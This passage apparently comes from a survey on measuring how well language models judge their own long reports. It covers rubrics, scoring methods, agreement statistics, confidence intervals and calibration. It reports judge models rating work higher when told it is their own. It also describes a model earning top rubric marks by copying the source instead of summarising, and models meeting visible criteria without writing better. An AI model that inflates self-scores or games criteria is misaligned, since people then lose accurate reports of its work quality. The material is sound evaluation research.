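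Raters may disagree because a criterion is vague or because the task lacks context. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that leaves the decision to the judge. In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found that evaluative wording had only a small effect on disagreement, while missing context or ambiguity in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree. For a report, the writing task can reduce this ambiguity by stating the reader, the purpose and the length. For example, nobody can judge whether the bus report has enough detail without knowing whether it is for engineers or the town council.

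### Weighted points from a reference answer

In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) imitate an examiner using a marking scheme. GPT-4o splits a reference answer into points and gives each a weight of 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor). It then gives the text being judged 1, 0.5 or 0 credit for each point, depending on whether the text covers it fully, partly or not at all. A separate check flags each point that the text contradicts.

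coverage = sum of (credit × weight) ÷ sum of weights

conflict = sum of the weights of contradicted points ÷ sum of weights

For the bus report, an expert's reference might produce these points:

| Point in the reference | Weight | Credit | Contradicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra cost is not recovered within 12 years | 3 | 0 | yes |
| A rise in diesel prices could change the result | 2 | 0.5 | no |
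| Winter range is too short for the longest route | 2 | 1 | no |
| The depot needs a stronger power supply | 2 | 1 | no |
| Air pollution falls along the routes | 1 | 1 | no |

Coverage is (0 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.60, and conflict is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30. The conflict score catches the false conclusion only because the reference addresses the same question. It would miss an invented statistic on a subject the reference never mentions.

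The researchers tested the method on 702 questions in ten datasets, including summaries of meetings and questions about contracts. The table shows the average of their published rank correlations across the datasets.

| Method | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Coverage combined with a three-level overall score | 0.60 |
| Coverage | 0.58 |
| Conflict | 0.52 |
| Three-level overall score | 0.41 |
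| Five-level overall score | 0.40 |
| Checklist written from the question alone | 0.23 |

The combined method weights coverage at 80% and the three-level score at 20%. GPT-4o produced the rankings, wrote the points and gave the credits, although the paper's abstract describes the results as correlations with human annotations. Two PhD students checked a sample of the rankings and agreed with over 85% of them. The test was also fairly easy, because each comparison used three answers that GPT-4o had placed well apart in a ranking of ten.

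The weights contributed almost nothing. On the three datasets where the researchers tried alternatives, coverage had an average correlation of 0.488 whether the weights were 3-2-1 or equal, and 0.466 when they were random. Removing partial credit lowered the average more, to 0.428. The method's advantage over the checklist probably comes mostly from having the reference answer, which the checklist's writer never saw.

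Yu and colleagues suggest that a strong model could write a reference answer where none exists, but this is risky in self-evaluation. If the model that miscalculated the payback in the bus report also writes the reference, it may repeat the mistake there as a critical point, and the report would then get full credit for it.

### Giving people and the model the same instructions

If the experts are instructed to check whether the figures support the conclusion, but the model is prompted only to judge how good the report is, a disagreement between them is weak evidence about the model's judgment, because the model may have answered a different question.

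This happens in published work. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* sets the fluency instructions for SummEval's human raters beside the ones that three later papers gave to model judges:

| | Definition of fluency | Scale | Texts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval's human raters | well-written, grammatical sentences | 1 to 5 | five together |
| First paper | grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | 1 to 3 | one |
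| Second paper | the original one, with "disfluency" as the name of the lowest score | 1 to 5 and 1 to 100 | one |
| Third paper | none | 1 to 10, or a choice of two | one or two |

The differences can distort more than the level of the scores. A three-point scale creates ties between summaries that people separated on a five-point scale. A rater who sees five summaries can adjust each score in light of the others, but a judge that sees only one can't. The altered definitions could also make a judge look better than it is, if they happen to describe what the human raters actually paid attention to.

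People and the model should get the same wording, scale, examples and source material, and see the same number of texts at a time. If experts may search the web, the model should be able to as well. Researchers should report any unavoidable differences when they publish the study.

Models given the same scoring guidelines may interpret them differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites evidence that models often apply their own idea of a criterion and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. One way to test whether a model separates two qualities is to damage only one of them. For example, shuffling the sections of a report should lower its score for organisation much more than its score for accuracy. If both scores fall by the same amount, the model is probably basing them on a single general impression of the report.

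### When the model writes or sees the criteria

A model that writes its own criteria can leave out whatever it doesn't notice. The model that made the payback error may write ten sensible criteria about buses, none of them about whether the savings cover the cost before the bus wears out. It will then apply the list correctly and still give its report a high score.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much worse model-written criteria are than human-written ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to chat, coding, science and other prompts, and had people write two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. Judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the human criteria than with the model-written ones. The models were good at listing explicit requests but often missed implied ones, such as the need for rest stops on a walking tour for elderly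 people.

The researchers deliberately chose pairs where length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary texts. Most of the answers were much shorter than a report, and the judges were not assessing their own work. Still, giving models more computation did not close the gap, which suggests that too little computation isn't the only reason they miss implied requirements.

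If a model sees the human criteria before it writes, it can add a sentence for each one, and the score then measures how well it follows a list. The writing prompt should therefore leave out the detailed criteria and their points. To be fair to the model, the prompt should still state the question, the reader, the length and any real requirements, because a writer has to know what the reader wants.

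*Beyond In-Context Learning* (Do, Duong et al., 2025) presents LongGuide, a system that has a model write to criteria it chose itself. The model selects quality measures, such as informativeness and coherence, from a list of 27 and uses them to score up to 50 reference answers. It turns the average scores into written guidelines for new texts. The system also works out the usual length of the reference answers, then tests which combination of quality and length guidelines works best.

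The quality guidelines alone had mixed effects. With Mistral-7B and no worked examples, they raised word overlap with the reference texts (ROUGE-L) from 22.2 to 27.8 on summaries of chat messages. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, they lowered it from 19.2 to 18.4, while the length guidelines alone raised it to 22.5. So instructions based on the model's own assessments of quality can make its writing worse, at least when measured by word overlap. These texts are short for long-form writing. The guidelines for chat summaries specified between 5 and 51 words.

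An earlier test in the same paper shows more clearly how a text can meet the scoring criteria and still be bad. Several models summarised chats after seeing five examples, and ChatGPT scored the results on six criteria. Qwen2.5-7B got top marks for relevance on 96% of its summaries and for factuality on 90% by copying out the chat. Its summaries averaged 281 tokens, while the examples in a parallel test of length had 17. None of the six criteria covered whether the text was short enough to be a summary.

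As a useful safeguard, LongGuide aims to match the scores of the reference answers rather than reach the highest possible scores. If good summaries score low for comprehensiveness, the guidelines specify a summary that isn't comprehensive. But the model still chooses the measures and gives the scores, so Do and colleagues also checked the results with human raters and other metrics.

For a self-evaluation study, people who know the subject should write the criteria from the writing task alone, before any reports exist. Zhang and colleagues had two people separately draft each list of criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a medical benchmark whose criteria are still under review, plans to settle reviewers' disagreements in writing before finalizing the criteria. The model under test should see the criteria only when it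 judges the reports, in a new conversation.

Developers sometimes want the model to see the criteria first, for instance when it uses them to revise a draft or when they serve as a training reward. A study of these cases needs a second measure that the model has not seen. If the model's scores on the criteria rise but experts who don't have the criteria still prefer the old drafts, the model has learned to satisfy the criteria without writing better.

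### A rubric for the bus report

The rubric below combines scores for separate qualities with a few yes-or-no checks. Each criterion covers a single behaviour, as in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). The model receives only the town's question, a description of the reader (a council without engineering knowledge) and a word limit. The limit is 1,800 to 2,200 words, so that length can't determine the result.

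| Quality | 1 (low) | 3 (middle) | 5 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | The conclusion contradicts the report's own evidence, or there is no conclusion | The conclusion follows, but the report ignores a serious objection | The conclusion follows, and the report answers the main objection and explains what would change its advice |
| Accuracy | A false figure or invented source affects the conclusion | There are errors, but the conclusion survives them | The claims checked are correct, and the sources support them |
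| Coverage | No more than one of the five facts below | Three of the five | All five |
| Organisation | The reader has to search for the answer, or sections contradict each other | The answer is easy to find, but some sections repeat others | The answer comes first, and every section helps to explain it |

Scores of 2 and 4 are for reports between two descriptions. The five facts are:

1. the price of each kind of bus;
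2. the time needed to recover the extra cost, compared with the 12-year life of a bus;
3. the winter range, compared with the longest route;
4. the power supply at the depot;
5. the effect of a change in diesel prices.

A fact counts only if the report uses it to answer the question, rather than mentioning it in passing. To score accuracy, every rater and the model check the same ten randomly chosen claims, plus any figure the conclusion depends on. They count each fault once, under the quality it damages most.

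The overall score is the plain average of the four scores, because more precise weights would probably change it little. But if argument or accuracy scores 1, the overall score can't be higher than 2.

The bus report gets 1 for argument, 4 for accuracy and 5 for organisation. Its coverage score drops from 5 in the first table to 3, because it never compares the payback time with the life of a bus and mentions diesel prices without saying how they affect the result. The average is 3.25, and the limit lowers it to 2. A council member who sees only the final number will now know that something is badly wrong, and can use the separate scores to find the problem.

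Before the study, the researchers should try the rubric on a blank page and on a few reports that won't be part of it. A blank page should get the lowest score for every quality. If it doesn't, some criterion is giving credit just for the absence of mistakes. If the trial reports all get the same score on one quality, the descriptions of its score levels need rewriting. Raters should also have space to record any serious fault the rubric missed.

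## Asking the model for scores and comparing them with human scores

Once the reports, the rubric and the human scores are ready, the model judges the same reports. The wording of the request and the way researchers read the reply can both change the result, so researchers should decide on both before calculating agreement.

### Ways to get a verdict

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model to write a number, but the written number leaves out some of the information the model produces. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that for one draft it gives a probability of 0.45 to a score of 7, 0.40 to 8 and 0.15 to 9. For another draft it gives 0.55 to 7, 0.40 to 6 and 0.05 to 5. If it always writes the most likely token, both drafts get a 7. The averages weighted by probability are 7.70 and 6.50, which show a clear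 preference for the first draft.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of chatbot answers, most of them much shorter than a report. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When models scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 72% of those. Even on a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o still tied on 20% of pairs.

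For a yes-or-no criterion, the equivalent score is

P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)).

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) used this formula when its models judged whether a summary of two to ten sentences contained a flaw. Two summaries that both get a "yes" can still score 0.9 and 0.6, so researchers can rank them.

The formula can also produce a meaningless number, because it ignores every token except "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "no" has 0.01, the score is 0.75, although the model had a 96% chance of writing something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this fault in lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating how confident a model is in its answers. The library's default method reads the probability of "True", but the three Qwen3 models tested were usually about to write an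 answer letter or a label instead. On 500 multiple-choice questions, "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability of about one in ten billion or less.

The library's scores were no better than chance at separating the models' right answers from their wrong ones on those questions, and worse than chance on a set of trivia questions. When Guo and colleagues supplied the start of the reply and read the labels the prompt had offered, the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose to 0.63 and 0.87 respectively (guessing would give 0.5). The models were judging their own answers, but these were short and factual. Dividing the tiny probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" worked about as well, so a low total is a warning but doesn't prove that the score is useless.

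Anyone who uses token probabilities should therefore check which token is most likely where the answer should appear, and the total probability of the permitted answers. Guo and colleagues treat a total below one half as a warning. The permitted answers also need different first tokens. On a scale from 1 to 10, some models write 10 as a "1" followed by a "0", so the probability of "1" covers both the lowest score and the highest. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this.

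Another method is to have the model write a critique before the score. In Wang and colleagues' tests, writing a short explanation first reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities from about 10% of the scale to 4%, so averaging over those probabilities added little to the written score. Scoring without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the average. With the written score alone, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with an explanation (85.1% against 84.0%). These results may not hold for a 10,000-token report, where a critique could make the model check sections it would otherwise skip.

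A critique is also useful evidence, because a model can give the right score for a bad reason. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) describes how GPT-4 lowered summaries' scores for faults unrelated to the quality it was scoring. Researchers can compare the faults the model names in its critique with those the experts listed.

In pairwise judging, researchers can present the two reports in both orders and average the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives report A a 0.90 probability of being better when A comes first, and 0.40 when A comes second. Its written choice changes from A to B, but the average of 0.65 still favours A. A study should also publish how often the choice flips with the order, since this happened often on LongJudgeBench.

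Many commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities. In that case, researchers can approximate the probability-weighted average score by asking the model the same question several times and averaging the scores it writes.

### The same conversation or a fresh one

If the model judges its report in the same conversation where it wrote the report, its context also includes the writing prompt, its notes and any reply from the user. The model may then give the report credit for an argument that appears only in the notes. The conversation also shows that the model wrote the report. In a fresh conversation, the context includes only what the researchers supply.

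Switching to a fresh conversation therefore changes several things, and it is not yet known how much each one matters for long reports. A study could separate them by using three fresh conversations: one with the report alone, one with the report and the notes, and one with the report and a sentence saying that the model wrote it.

There is good evidence that models give higher scores to work they are told is their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then score selections from 1 to 7. The ingredients were ready-made sentences, the same for every model, so writing style couldn't affect the scores. The researchers told each judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, and the label was false half the time. Selections labelled as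 the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, regardless of which model had made them.

All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's, but in different ways. Compared with no label, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 points for selections labelled as its own and barely changed them for those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 did the opposite, lowering its scores by 0.34 points for selections labelled as another model's. A study therefore needs a condition with no label to show whether a model overrates its own work or underrates other models' work.

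Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals written by the same ten models. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. These shifts are small compared with the gaps of two or three points between model and human scores in *Agent Laboratory*, but they could still change which of two nearly equal drafts scores higher.

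Naming the writer can have a larger effect. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's blog posts with the writer's true name, a false name or no name attached. False names moved quality ratings by up to 12 percentage points. Ratings may reflect a named model's reputation as well as whether the judge thinks the post is its own, so this result is weaker evidence about self-evaluation.

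The main measurement should use a fresh conversation without a label. If a product will have the model review its draft in the original conversation, the study should also test that setup, because the results may differ.

### How many times to ask

A model can give the same report a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this by giving three open models the same prompt three times with the same settings. The models judged other systems' texts, not their own. In one task, SummaC, they marked summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source. The agreement between a model's own runs (alpha) was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B.

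Agreement was lower on MT-Bench, where the judge compares two chatbots' replies over two turns of conversation. The three models' agreement scores were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen3-32B, the steadiest, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. On SummEval, the Qwen models repeated their scores for coherence and consistency fairly reliably, but not their scores for fluency.

Models pick their tokens partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes most of that randomness but does not make the judgment better. On SummaC, a majority vote over three runs was more accurate than a single run for all three models, and a run at temperature zero was slightly less accurate than either.

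| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | No randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

At temperature zero, a model that assigns nearly equal probability to 6 and 7 will write the same number almost every time, so repeated runs look stable and don't show how close the two scores were.

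Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found that the agreement between runs hardly changed. That doesn't mean extra runs are useless. Alpha measures how reliable a single run is, and more runs only estimate that figure more precisely. The average of several runs is more reliable than one run, and a standard formula predicts by how much. If one run has reliability r, the average of k runs has

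k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The table applies the formula to three of the values above.

| One run | Three runs | Five runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Five runs per text is a sensible default. A pilot with about 20 texts will show whether three are enough or whether the scores vary so much that ten are needed. The study should use the average as the model's score and report the typical spread between runs in points. Extra runs reduce only random error, so averaging will not correct the score if the model overlooks the same invented citation every time.

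### Five reports and five statistics

Suppose a model wrote five reports, and experts and the model scored them out of 10.

| Report | Human score | Self-score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 5.4 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the experts. Five reports make ten pairs. The model orders seven correctly, reverses one (A and B) and ties two (A with C, and D with E). Its accuracy is 70% if ties count as wrong, 80% if they count as half correct, and 87.5% if they are left out. Studies use all three conventions, so each has to state which one it uses.

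**Kendall's tau-b** starts from the same pairs. It subtracts the reversed pairs from the correct ones and adjusts for ties:

tau-b = (correct − reversed) ÷ √(pairs the experts did not tie × pairs the model did not tie)

Here that is (7 − 1) ÷ √(10 × 8) = 0.67. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

**Spearman's correlation** replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks follow a straight line. Tied reports share the average of their ranks, so the model's ranks for A to E are 2.5, 1, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The correlation is 0.79. Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's for the same data, so one study's Spearman figure can't be compared with another's Kendall figure. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), for example, lists one GPT-4 judge's average correlation with SummEval's ratings as 0.52 by Spearman's method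 and 0.42 by Kendall's.

**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the two scores, regardless of which is higher. It is 2.4 points here, the same as the average excess, because the model never scores a report too low. Giving every report the experts' average of 5.4 would produce an error of only 1.68, so the self-scores, taken at face value, are less accurate than the same guess for every report.

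Subtracting the average excess of 2.4 from every self-score lowers the error to 1.12, which beats the constant. So the original self-scores are useful for telling which reports are better, but they are far too high. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order unchanged, so tau-b is still 0.67.

Both of those errors are slightly too low, because the excess and the human average were calculated from the same reports they were tested on. A fairer method calculates the excess or the average for each report from the other four. The error is then 1.40 for the corrected self-scores and 2.10 for the constant, so the corrected self-scores are still more accurate.

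The correction also leaves the model's scores too close together. The experts' scores range from 3 to 8, but the model's original scores range only from 7 to 9. After the subtraction, the best report's score is 2.4 points below the experts' score, and the worst report's is 1.6 points above it. A product that accepts reports scoring at least 7 would accept all five using the original self-scores, none using the corrected ones, and two using the experts' scores.

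Five reports are also too few to prove much. If the model had assigned its five scores at random, it would have matched the experts' order at least this well one time in ten.

**Cohen's kappa** suits verdicts in categories, such as "met" and "not met", but not the ten-point scores in this example, because it treats scoring 8 instead of 7 the same as scoring 8 instead of 3. Weighted kappa counts larger differences as worse.

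### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose experts find that a set of reports meets 90 of 100 criteria. A judge that answers "met" every time, without reading anything, agrees with them on 90%. Kappa removes the agreement to expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own rate of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. For this judge it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) ÷ 0.1 = 0.

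A second judge finds five of the ten unmet criteria and wrongly rejects five that the reports met. It also agrees with the experts on 90%, but chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.44. Both judges have the same raw agreement, although only the second can find any faults. This difference matters in self-evaluation because a capable model's reports will meet most criteria, and its users need to know about the few they miss.

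*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) provides the broadest evidence on the difference between exact agreement and kappa. It tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points below exact agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 84.9% exact agreement. The study did not test self-evaluation, and its texts were much shorter than reports.

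Chance can explain less than half of the gap between exact agreement and kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, and with three it gives 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Exact agreement leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, and a judge that rarely declares a tie gets most of those pairs wrong. On RewardBench, which has no ties, Gemini's kappa was only 6 points below its exact agreement. A study should therefore calculate exact agreement and kappa on the same items.

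A kappa of 0.5 on MT-Bench is better than it looks. In the part of the benchmark that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, people agreed with each other on 83% of verdicts, but their alpha was only 0.48. The human agreement ceiling must be calculated with the same statistic as the judge's result.

The judges' ranks also depended on the benchmark. Norman and colleagues report shifts of up to 14 places, but one of their tables implies a shift of 15 for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The two benchmarks test different skills, since MT-Bench uses human preferences as labels and JudgeBench uses objective correctness.

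Some of the changes in rank between the two benchmarks are probably noise, because all 21 judges fell within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, with an average gap of less than a point between neighbours. On JudgeBench they were spread over 60 points. Whether or not the changes are noise, a good rank on chatbot answers is little reason to trust a model's judgments of its own long reports.

A judge can also be consistent between runs and still be biased. Norman and colleagues ran most of the judges several times at temperature zero, and Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.99 between runs. It also had the strongest preference for one position, with a win rate for the first answer 19 points away from an even split.

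### Ranking systems and ranking one model's drafts

A judge's scores can correlate well with human scores across a whole dataset even when the judge can't pick the best draft. Suppose a model writes three reports on an easy topic and three on a hard one.

| Topic | Human scores | Self-scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, 7, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Hard | 4, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |

The model ranked the reports on each topic in exactly the reverse of the human order. The Pearson correlation over all six reports is still 0.71, which many researchers would call good, but only because the model can tell an easy topic from a hard one.

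In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts, after removing each prompt's average. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg does not describe them as human ratings.

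The weaker figure is the one that matters for choosing an answer. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − average quality) ÷ (quality of the best − average quality)

GPT-5 recovered 21%. Ties caused much of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave two-thirds of pairs equal scores. If the five reports in the earlier example were drafts on one topic, the model would choose B, and its recovery would be (7 − 5.4) ÷ (8 − 5.4) = 62%.

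Easy comparisons can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to every prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers. SummEval's much weaker systems can have the same effect.

Asking the model to choose directly between answers may help. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 rated the two answers as tied 60% of the time when it scored them separately and 4% of the time when it compared them. Recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were very easy, which inflates both figures. The advantage disappeared in a smaller test with four candidates and a strict token limit, so a study should test the method with the number of drafts it will use.

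A small pilot comes closest to the self-evaluation case, because all the candidates for a prompt came from one model. Over 24 prompts, the judge's overall correlation was 0.70, but it picked the best of four answers only 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its recovery was 2%. The reference scores came from GPT-5.2 rather than people, and 24 prompts are too few for a firm estimate. Still, the pilot shows that a judge with a high overall correlation can be poor at picking the best answer when the candidates are close in quality.

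Other judges did better on the main kind of task. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69%, while three of the other four judges recovered less than 45%. Choosing among similar answers is therefore hard but possible.

For self-evaluation, the researchers should calculate the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores separately for each prompt, then average the results. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) describes both this method and the alternative of calculating one correlation across the whole dataset. The per-prompt method usually compares outputs from several systems, but here it needs to compare several drafts by the same model.

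A model's scores for one report on each of many topics are useful for a different purpose, which is finding the reports that most need a person's attention. Topic difficulty can inflate the correlation with human scores, however, so the two results belong in separate rows of a table.

The correlation between model and human scores is undefined when the model gives every text the same score. This happened in the 2023 study of summaries, where GPT-4 gave full marks for consistency to all 100 summaries by one system. Leaving such cases out would make the model look like a better judge, because these are the cases where it failed to distinguish between texts. A study can instead count each one as a correlation of zero and report how many there were.

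### Confidence intervals

Four drafts on the same topic are not four independent pieces of evidence. If the model misunderstands electric buses, for example, it will probably overrate all four drafts about them. A confidence interval calculated as if the scores were independent will then be too narrow.

The remedy is to resample prompts. With 40 prompts and four drafts for each, the steps are:

1. Draw 40 prompts at random from the 40, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
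2. Keep all the drafts, human scores and self-scores that belong to each drawn prompt.
3. Recalculate the statistic, such as tau-b or the average excess.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Landesberg used this method and got an interval of 0.23 to 0.30 for the within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Saunders and colleagues had already resampled whole passages to calculate some of their error bars in 2022.

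Accounting for shared topics can make the margin of error much larger. If the excess varies between reports with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and errors on the same topic have a correlation of 0.5, treating the 160 drafts as independent gives a margin of about 0.23 points. Accounting for the shared topics gives 0.37, the same as for 64 independent drafts. Adding prompts would reduce that margin much faster than adding drafts per prompt.

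MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs come from only 80 questions, and Norman and colleagues give a single figure for each judge, without an interval. Differences of less than a point between judges next to each other in the ranking could easily change with a different set of 80 questions.

Asking a model to score its own report five times gives a better estimate of its typical score for that report than asking once, but the five scores are still evidence about only one report. To compare two ways of asking for a score, researchers should use the same resampled prompts for both and calculate an interval for the difference.

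### When an answer is partly correct

Calibration research began with answers that are either right or wrong. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. This definition doesn't work for a report, because "70%" could mean that the report has a 70% chance of being perfect or that the model is certain the report is 70% correct.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, proposed giving each possible grade its own probability. A model might put 10% on a grade of 3 out of 5, 60% on a 4 and 30% on a 5. They obtained these probabilities in two ways. In one, the model graded its own answer many times, and the share of runs that gave each grade became its probability. In the other, the model wrote several more answers to the same question, and their similarity to the original measured its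 confidence.

They compared the probabilities with the grades using three measures:

- **ECE-M** takes each grade in turn and measures the gap between the model's confidence in that grade and how often the grade really occurs. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to common grades.
- **Correlation** compares the model's expected grade for each answer with the reference grade.
- **Selective F1** tests whether the model can pick out the answers above a quality threshold. It combines precision (the share of the chosen answers that are good) with recall (the share of the good answers that it chose).

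The five reports show how selective F1 works. Suppose a report is good if its human score is at least 7, so A and B are good. If the model chooses every report it scored 7 or more, it chooses all five, with a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.57. Raising the cutoff to 8 drops D and E, and F1 rises to 0.80. A higher cutoff can therefore make up for inflated scores, but researchers have to choose it using reports other than the ones they test on.

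In the tests, five models that are now old, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, judged their own answers to three sets of questions and their own summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-4 supplied the reference grades for three of these four sets, and a rule that matched lists of names supplied them for the fourth, so the results mostly measure agreement with GPT-4.

Self-grades had an average correlation of only 0.16 to 0.27 with the reference grades, depending on the dataset. Comparing several answers did much better on the two factual sets (0.47 and 0.39), but no better on open-ended explanations (0.25) or summaries (0.16). Two answers to a factual question should contain the same facts, but two good explanations can differ.

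No single measure was enough to judge a method. One simple method put almost all its confidence in the lowest grade for every answer. On one of the factual sets, its ECE-M was slightly better than self-grading's, yet its correlation was 0.01 and it identified none of the good answers. ECE-M also treats neighbouring grades as unrelated, so when an answer deserves a 5, it penalises confidence in a 4 as much as confidence in a 0.

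*Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2024) found that confidence measures for summaries ranked differently depending on which metric supplied the quality scores. Researchers who replace human ratings with an automatic metric may therefore choose the wrong confidence measure.

Wang and colleagues replaced the single correct verdict with the share of people who preferred each answer, and measured how far the judge's probability was from that share. This suits long reports because readers often disagree about them.

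Landesberg compared ways of getting such a probability for a pairwise choice. Asking GPT-5 to write the probability that one answer was better gave an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. This helps researchers who use commercial models, since they can always ask for a written probability. Norman and colleagues left calibration out of their study because most of their providers hide the token probabilities they would have needed to measure it.

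Correcting the level of the scores does little to help choose between drafts. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores with a curve that could stretch or shift them but not change their order. The overall correlation with the reference scores improved by about 23%, but recovery hardly changed.

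## What models know about the quality of their own text

A model can recognise that a text it wrote is bad, because spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Experiments since 2022 have tested how far this holds, mostly by having the model choose among its own drafts, predict a draft's score, or revise a draft after judging it. Few use long text, and even fewer compare the model's judgments with an expert's.

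### Writing, detecting and criticising

The models in experiments from before 2025 are obsolete, but the experiments' designs are still useful. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI collected over 6,000 questions about some 2,000 stories and articles. Each question called for a summary of one aspect of the text, such as a story's setting. Most of the texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens, and the summaries had two to ten sentences.

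The researchers trained a single model to write these summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the correct criticism was that the setting is a video game. Because one model did all three jobs, anything it learned for one was available for the others. The researchers repeated this with five models of increasing capability.

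To compare the three abilities on one scale, they turned each into a way of choosing between two drafts:

1. The model writes two summaries in answer to the same question.
2. For writing, the researchers take one of the two at random.
3. For detection, they keep the summary to which the model gives the lower probability of a flaw.
4. For critique, the model criticises both summaries, a person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious fault.
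5. People rate the summaries that each method kept.

Suppose the average ratings on a seven-point scale are 5.0 for writing, 5.4 for detection and 5.2 for critique. The gap of 0.4 between writing and detection measures how well the model can tell which of its drafts is worse. The gap of 0.2 between writing and critique measures how much its criticisms help in making the same choice. The gap of 0.2 between critique and detection suggests that the model can tell that some drafts are flawed without being able to say why.

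Detection and critique both beat writing on every task that the models could do at all, but any choice slightly better than random would be enough to produce this result. The possible margin was also limited. When people compared the chosen summary with an ordinary draft, even a perfect chooser could win only 75% of the time, because half the time the ordinary draft is the better of the two and the comparison is a tie.

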